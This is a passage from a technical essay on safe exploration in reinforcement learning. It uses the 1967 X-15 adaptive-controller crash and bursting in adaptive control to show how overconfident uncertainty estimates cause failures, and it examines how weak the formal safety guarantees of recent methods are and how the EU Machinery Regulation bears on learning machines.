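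Wrong uncertainty estimates harm certified exploration most directly. If the cart's controller starts with an estimated standard deviation of 0.25 for b instead of 0.5, its first certified push increases from 0.40 to 0.53. The real chance of hitting the wall rises from 0.4% to 5%, but the certificate looks the same.

Backup methods fail by switching too late. In the earlier SOOPER example, halving the uncertainty lowers the car's total from 11 to 9. This is within its budget of 10, so the car takes the turn instead of switching to its backup.

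Training across simulators has the same problem when all the simulators share a mistake, because they agree with each other and the penalty for disagreement disappears. Asking for help is less vulnerable, at least in the version from Plaut's team, because the agent decides when to ask using a distance that doesn't depend on a dynamics model.

The mistakes also differ in how they are discovered. An optimistic controller's mistake shows up when a policy performs worse than predicted. A pessimistic controller that is overconfident about safety may get the data that would correct it only by crashing.

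## Harm from exploration in real systems and what safety guarantees cover

The harm a crash does depends on the machine, and most of the crashes in the experiments described so far happened in simulators or involved small robots and model cars. The clearest case of a self-adjusting controller contributing to a death dates from 15 November 1967, when an X-15 research aircraft broke up over California, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the first and only aerospace accident to kill crew aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

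### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was a rocket plane released from a B-52 bomber at 45,000 feet. On a high flight it climbed above almost all the air and returned a few minutes later, so its control surfaces went from having almost no effect to having a very strong one. Its controller therefore had to keep changing its *gain*, the size of its correction for a given error. The regulator cart shows why. If b is 0.1, a push of 10 times the distance from the mark cancels that distance exactly. If b rises to 1 and the gain stays at 10, each push sends the cart nine times as far out on the other side.

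On the first two X-15s, the pilot selected the gains. The third had the MH-96 controller, which set its own gains. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised the gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset level. It found its limit by reaching it, without learning a dynamics model or planning experiments.

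The design flew 65 times, and its engineers didn't need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately beforehand. NASA's staff considered it better than the conventional controllers for flights out of the atmosphere.

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives a timeline of Adams's last flight. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip began arcing, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Management had not required environmental tests of this equipment because it didn't count as critical to the flight. Adams reported warning lights for his computer and instruments, while the ground controller kept telling him he was on course.

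The nose of Adams's aircraft was drifting to the right, and the control room had no display of heading. According to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*, the aircraft was pointing 15 degrees off course when it reached its peak altitude of 266,000 feet. It was soon descending sideways, and at 230,000 feet it went into a spin while traveling at five times the speed of sound.

The aircraft came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, in an upside-down dive. According to the biography, Adams had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. Then the MH-96 went into a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation. The control surfaces swung back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second, and the gain stayed high as the air grew denser. The aircraft broke up near 65,000 feet, under loads of more than 15 g.

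The biography puts the break-up 10 minutes and 35 seconds after launch, while the timeline from Barshi's team puts it at 4 minutes and 47 seconds. The shorter time must be right, because the aircraft was falling at 160,000 feet per minute and would have hit the ground within 45 seconds of leaving the spin. The original accident board listed possible vertigo as a cause, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experiments. They emphasise that his main attitude display had two modes, and that his control inputs late in the flight fit the wrong mode.

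### What the controller contributed

NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes the initiating event as an electrical anomaly in an experiment, so the MH-96 didn't start the accident. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) trace the loss of control to a combination of electrical, flight-control and instrument failures. Barshi and colleagues also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the ground controllers had aborted it when they first saw signs of trouble.

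But the controller did destroy an aircraft that had already recovered from its spin. Barshi's team attributes the break-up to the loads from the limit cycle. They say Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control, but the evidence suggests he forgot.

The weakness was that the controller judged its safety margin by looking for a small, fast oscillation as the sign that its gain was too high. NASA's 1971 report explains that large, slow signals could overload the electronics and hide this oscillation, so the controller raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so overloading one could leave no control capacity for the other. In two incidents, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Engineers knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near maximum gain, but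 the controller's measurement could still indicate that the gain was safe. Error bars that are too narrow cause the same kind of failure in a learned model.

One accident in 65 flights is too little data to estimate a failure rate, particularly when so many other things went wrong. NASA also didn't give up on adaptive control, and the adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket uses concepts from the X-15.

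### Bursting, or the danger of too little information

Before the controller flew on the X-15, engineers connected the hardware to a ground simulator and found a different problem. The linkages had some slack, so small movements of the controls had no effect. While the aircraft was barely moving, the controller detected no oscillation and kept raising the gain. When something moved the controls past the slack, the system shook briefly until the gain came down. The engineers slowed the actuators and made the gain drop faster, which essentially eliminated the shaking of the pilot's controls.

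Control theorists call a closely related problem *bursting*. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (Anderson, 1985) links it to inputs that vary too little to be persistently exciting.

Suppose the regulator cart has a true b of 1 and its controller tries to cancel the whole distance x from the mark at every step. If its estimate of b is b̂, it pushes with −x/b̂, and each step leaves

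(1 − 1/b̂) × x

Now suppose that nothing disturbs the cart for a long time. The controller's pushes are tiny, so its measurements are mostly sensor noise. It also gradually discounts old data, as it must if the machine can change. The data then no longer constrain b̂, so it starts to drift.

At first this does no visible harm. With b̂ at 0.6, the cart overshoots the mark but ends up closer to it each time. But once b̂ falls below 0.5, every push makes the error larger. At 0.4, each step multiplies the error by −1.5, so an error of 1 centimetre grows to 7.6 centimetres in five steps. These larger pushes stand out from the sensor noise, and b̂ returns to about 1. The cart then settles down, its data become uninformative again, and the drift resumes.

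A burst can be hard to spot in the usual performance statistics. If the cart is normally 1 centimetre off, and a burst leaves it 30 centimetres off for ten steps out of every 10,000, the root-mean-square error rises only from 1 centimetre to about 1.4. That increase looks harmless, but during the burst the cart could hit a wall 20 centimetres away.

A controller that relies on ordinary operation for its data can become dangerous if it keeps updating its model after it stops exploring, because the data are so uninformative. Adding a little noise to the input prevents this, if the noise is strong enough to stand out from other disturbances. The controller can also stop updating when its data contain no useful information, or keep the estimate b̂ within a range that an engineer knows to be safe. The last two remedies don't need exploration, but the controller may take longer to notice a real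 change.

### A thin public record

Published accounts of reinforcement learning damaging real equipment are scarce, and I would not read that as evidence that such damage is rare.

Robotics papers usually report scores rather than hardware damage, and minor damage such as a stripped gear is not formally investigated. There has also been limited opportunity for accidents because, according to As and colleagues, reinforcement learning without any use of simulators remains largely limited.

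There are also few reported successes of safe learning on real equipment. As and colleagues say that some methods have learned safely from very few trials on real systems. They cite a 2022 study by Cooper and Netoff on deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes stimulate the brain, and 2019 work by Kirschner and colleagues, who tuned a particle accelerator. These methods descend from SafeOpt, so they tune settings between trials. An operator can look at each result before the next trial, which isn't possible with a race car whose controller outputs 60 actions a second.

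These cases show that safe learning can work on important equipment, but we can't estimate from them how often it fails, because laboratories have little reason to publish attempts they abandoned after an accident.

### What "safe" means in the theorems

Safe exploration became a standard topic in AI safety after Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed it as one of five practical research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that may experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The papers on SBSRL and SOOPER cite this work. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* states that learning agents "simply cannot risk taking actions that lead to catastrophic outcomes".

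The theorems promise something weaker. ActSafe, SBSRL and SOOPER keep the *expected* total cost of each episode within a budget. Suppose the budget is 1 and an accident costs 100. A policy with a 1% chance of an accident per episode has an expected cost of exactly 1, so it counts as safe. Over 100 episodes, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

and the guarantee still holds in every episode, including the one with the accident.

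A separate budget does have an advantage over simply subtracting a penalty from the reward, because a policy can't use high rewards to pay for extra accidents. But the budget itself still pays for some. To allow fewer, the designer can assign a higher cost to an accident:

| Cost of an accident | Chance allowed per episode | Chance of at least one in 100 episodes | Chance of at least one in 10,000 episodes |
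|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 63% | practically certain |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | practically certain |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

The number of episodes required by As and colleagues' theorem grows with the fourth power of the largest possible cost per step, once that cost is large enough to dominate the other constants. Raising the cost assigned to an accident from 100 to 10,000 therefore multiplies the required exploration by at least 100 million. New policies would also have to be about 100 times closer to policies already in the safe set before the controller could add them.

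A budget of zero allows no accidents. ActSafe's pendulum test used one, but the paper's theory assumes Gaussian noise, which has no maximum. If a large enough disturbance could push the machine into an unsafe state, every policy would have an expected cost above zero, so none would meet the budget.

SOOPER's theorem has a further gap because it discounts future costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, an accident that costs 100 at step 500 counts as

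100 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.66

A policy that was certain to crash at step 500, and caused no other harm, would be within a budget of 1. A machine that acts 60 times a second reaches step 500 after about eight seconds. The SOOPER experiments measured undiscounted costs, which is a stricter test than the theorem requires. An engineer who wanted to rely on the theorem would need a discount factor much closer to 1.

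### Limits at every step, and the meaning of δ

SafeMPC and SageDynX provide the stronger guarantee that the machine stays within its limits at every step. This is closer to what most people mean by safe. Vignola and colleagues and the SOOPER paper leave such guarantees to future work.

The probability in a safety guarantee can apply to each step or to the whole run, and the same probability is a much weaker guarantee if it applies only to each step. If a controller has a 99.9% chance of staying within its limits at each step, and it acts 60 times a second, it will exceed them about once every 17 seconds on average. SafeMPC and SageDynX avoid this problem because a single failure probability δ covers the whole run.

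The δ in the ActSafe, SBSRL and SOOPER theorems also covers all episodes together, but it applies to the budget. The expected cost stays within the budget throughout learning with probability at least 1 − δ, or 1 − 2δ for SBSRL. In the remaining cases, the theorems don't limit the harm. If a manufacturer sold 1,000 machines that each learned separately with δ = 5%, up to 50 on average could fall outside the guarantee, or up to 100 with SBSRL.

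Reducing δ, the stated failure probability, widens the error bars surprisingly little. At δ = 5%, the formula from Vignola's team gave the cart error bars of about 5.4 standard deviations after one push. Reducing δ 50,000-fold, to one in a million, widens them by 44%, to about 7.7.

δ covers only the chance that the data are unrepresentative, not the chance that an engineer chose the wrong complexity bound or left brake wear out of the state. If there is a 5% chance of such a mistake, reducing δ to one in a million hardly changes the real risk. The mistake would also make failures correlated, because 1,000 machines with the same wrong assumption could all lose their guarantee together.

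### Harm that the experiments do not count

The safety results in these papers usually begin after some data collection. On a real robot at 50 steps per second, the 200,000 unpenalised steps at the start of ActSafe's image-based tests would mean 67 minutes of driving with an unreliable model. As and colleagues argue that this realistically imitates how initial data is collected in a controlled or supervised setting. That is reasonable, but the supervisor would then be responsible for safety during the most dangerous part of learning. SBSRL's hardware test was better in this respect because its initial data came from a policy that was already safe.

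Assuming resets also understates the harm from exploration. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their method effectively requires manual resets, which are difficult in practice. The theorem assumes that the machine is intact at the start of each episode, however the last one ended. If an accident destroys the machine, the analysis therefore includes only the penalty the designer set for it within that episode, and not the loss of every later episode that the machine can no longer run.

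Safety guarantees also depend on the cost function. SBSRL's race-car test used the kinetic energy lost in collisions, which is a sensible measure of how hard the car hit the tyres but excludes other harm, such as motor wear. ActSafe's theory assumes that the cost function is known. SOOPER's practical version learns it from data, along with the reward. A learned cost function may be quite wrong about a type of accident that has never happened, which is the type a designer should worry about most.

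Finally, the experiments are too small to detect rare accidents. SBSRL's three learning runs on the real car totaled only 225 episodes. Even if none had included a serious collision, a true rate of 1.3% per episode would still have been consistent with the results at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, the researchers would have needed about 30,000 episodes without an accident. At one minute per episode, including the reset, that would take about three weeks of nonstop driving. The policy also changes as it learns, so a safe record with earlier policies is only limited evidence that the next one is safe.

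Averages make rare accidents even harder to see. In most of SOOPER's simulated tests, the reported cost is an average over 128 runs. One run with a cost of 100 would add only 0.78 to that average, which could still stay within a budget of 1.

### Who bears the risk

The system's designer chooses the budget, a single number that doesn't distinguish between damage to a robot and injury to a bystander. The people who benefit from exploration may not be the ones at risk. A patient whose brain stimulator tries new settings may benefit from the result, but a pedestrian near a car that is still learning bears some of the risk while most of the benefit goes to the car's owner and later customers. In the X-15 program, managers decided what equipment needed testing, and Adams had to fly with it.

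The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", including those that keep learning after they are sold. It replaces a 2006 directive and, under its published text, applies from January 2027. Manufacturers must assess the hazards that could foreseeably arise as this behaviour evolves, and the control system must keep the machine within its defined task and range of movement.

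The regulation also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, and this explicitly includes the learning phase. If a safety component's behaviour evolves through machine learning, the manufacturer can't certify it without an outside assessment.

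These rules seem to suit a fixed safety filter with a learning controller behind it. A filter that retrains itself, as Dyna-SAuR's does, would face closer scrutiny. A growing safe set could probably comply if it grew only within limits the manufacturer had fixed and justified beforehand. An expected-cost budget would be harder to defend as the only protection, because it permits some accidents by design.
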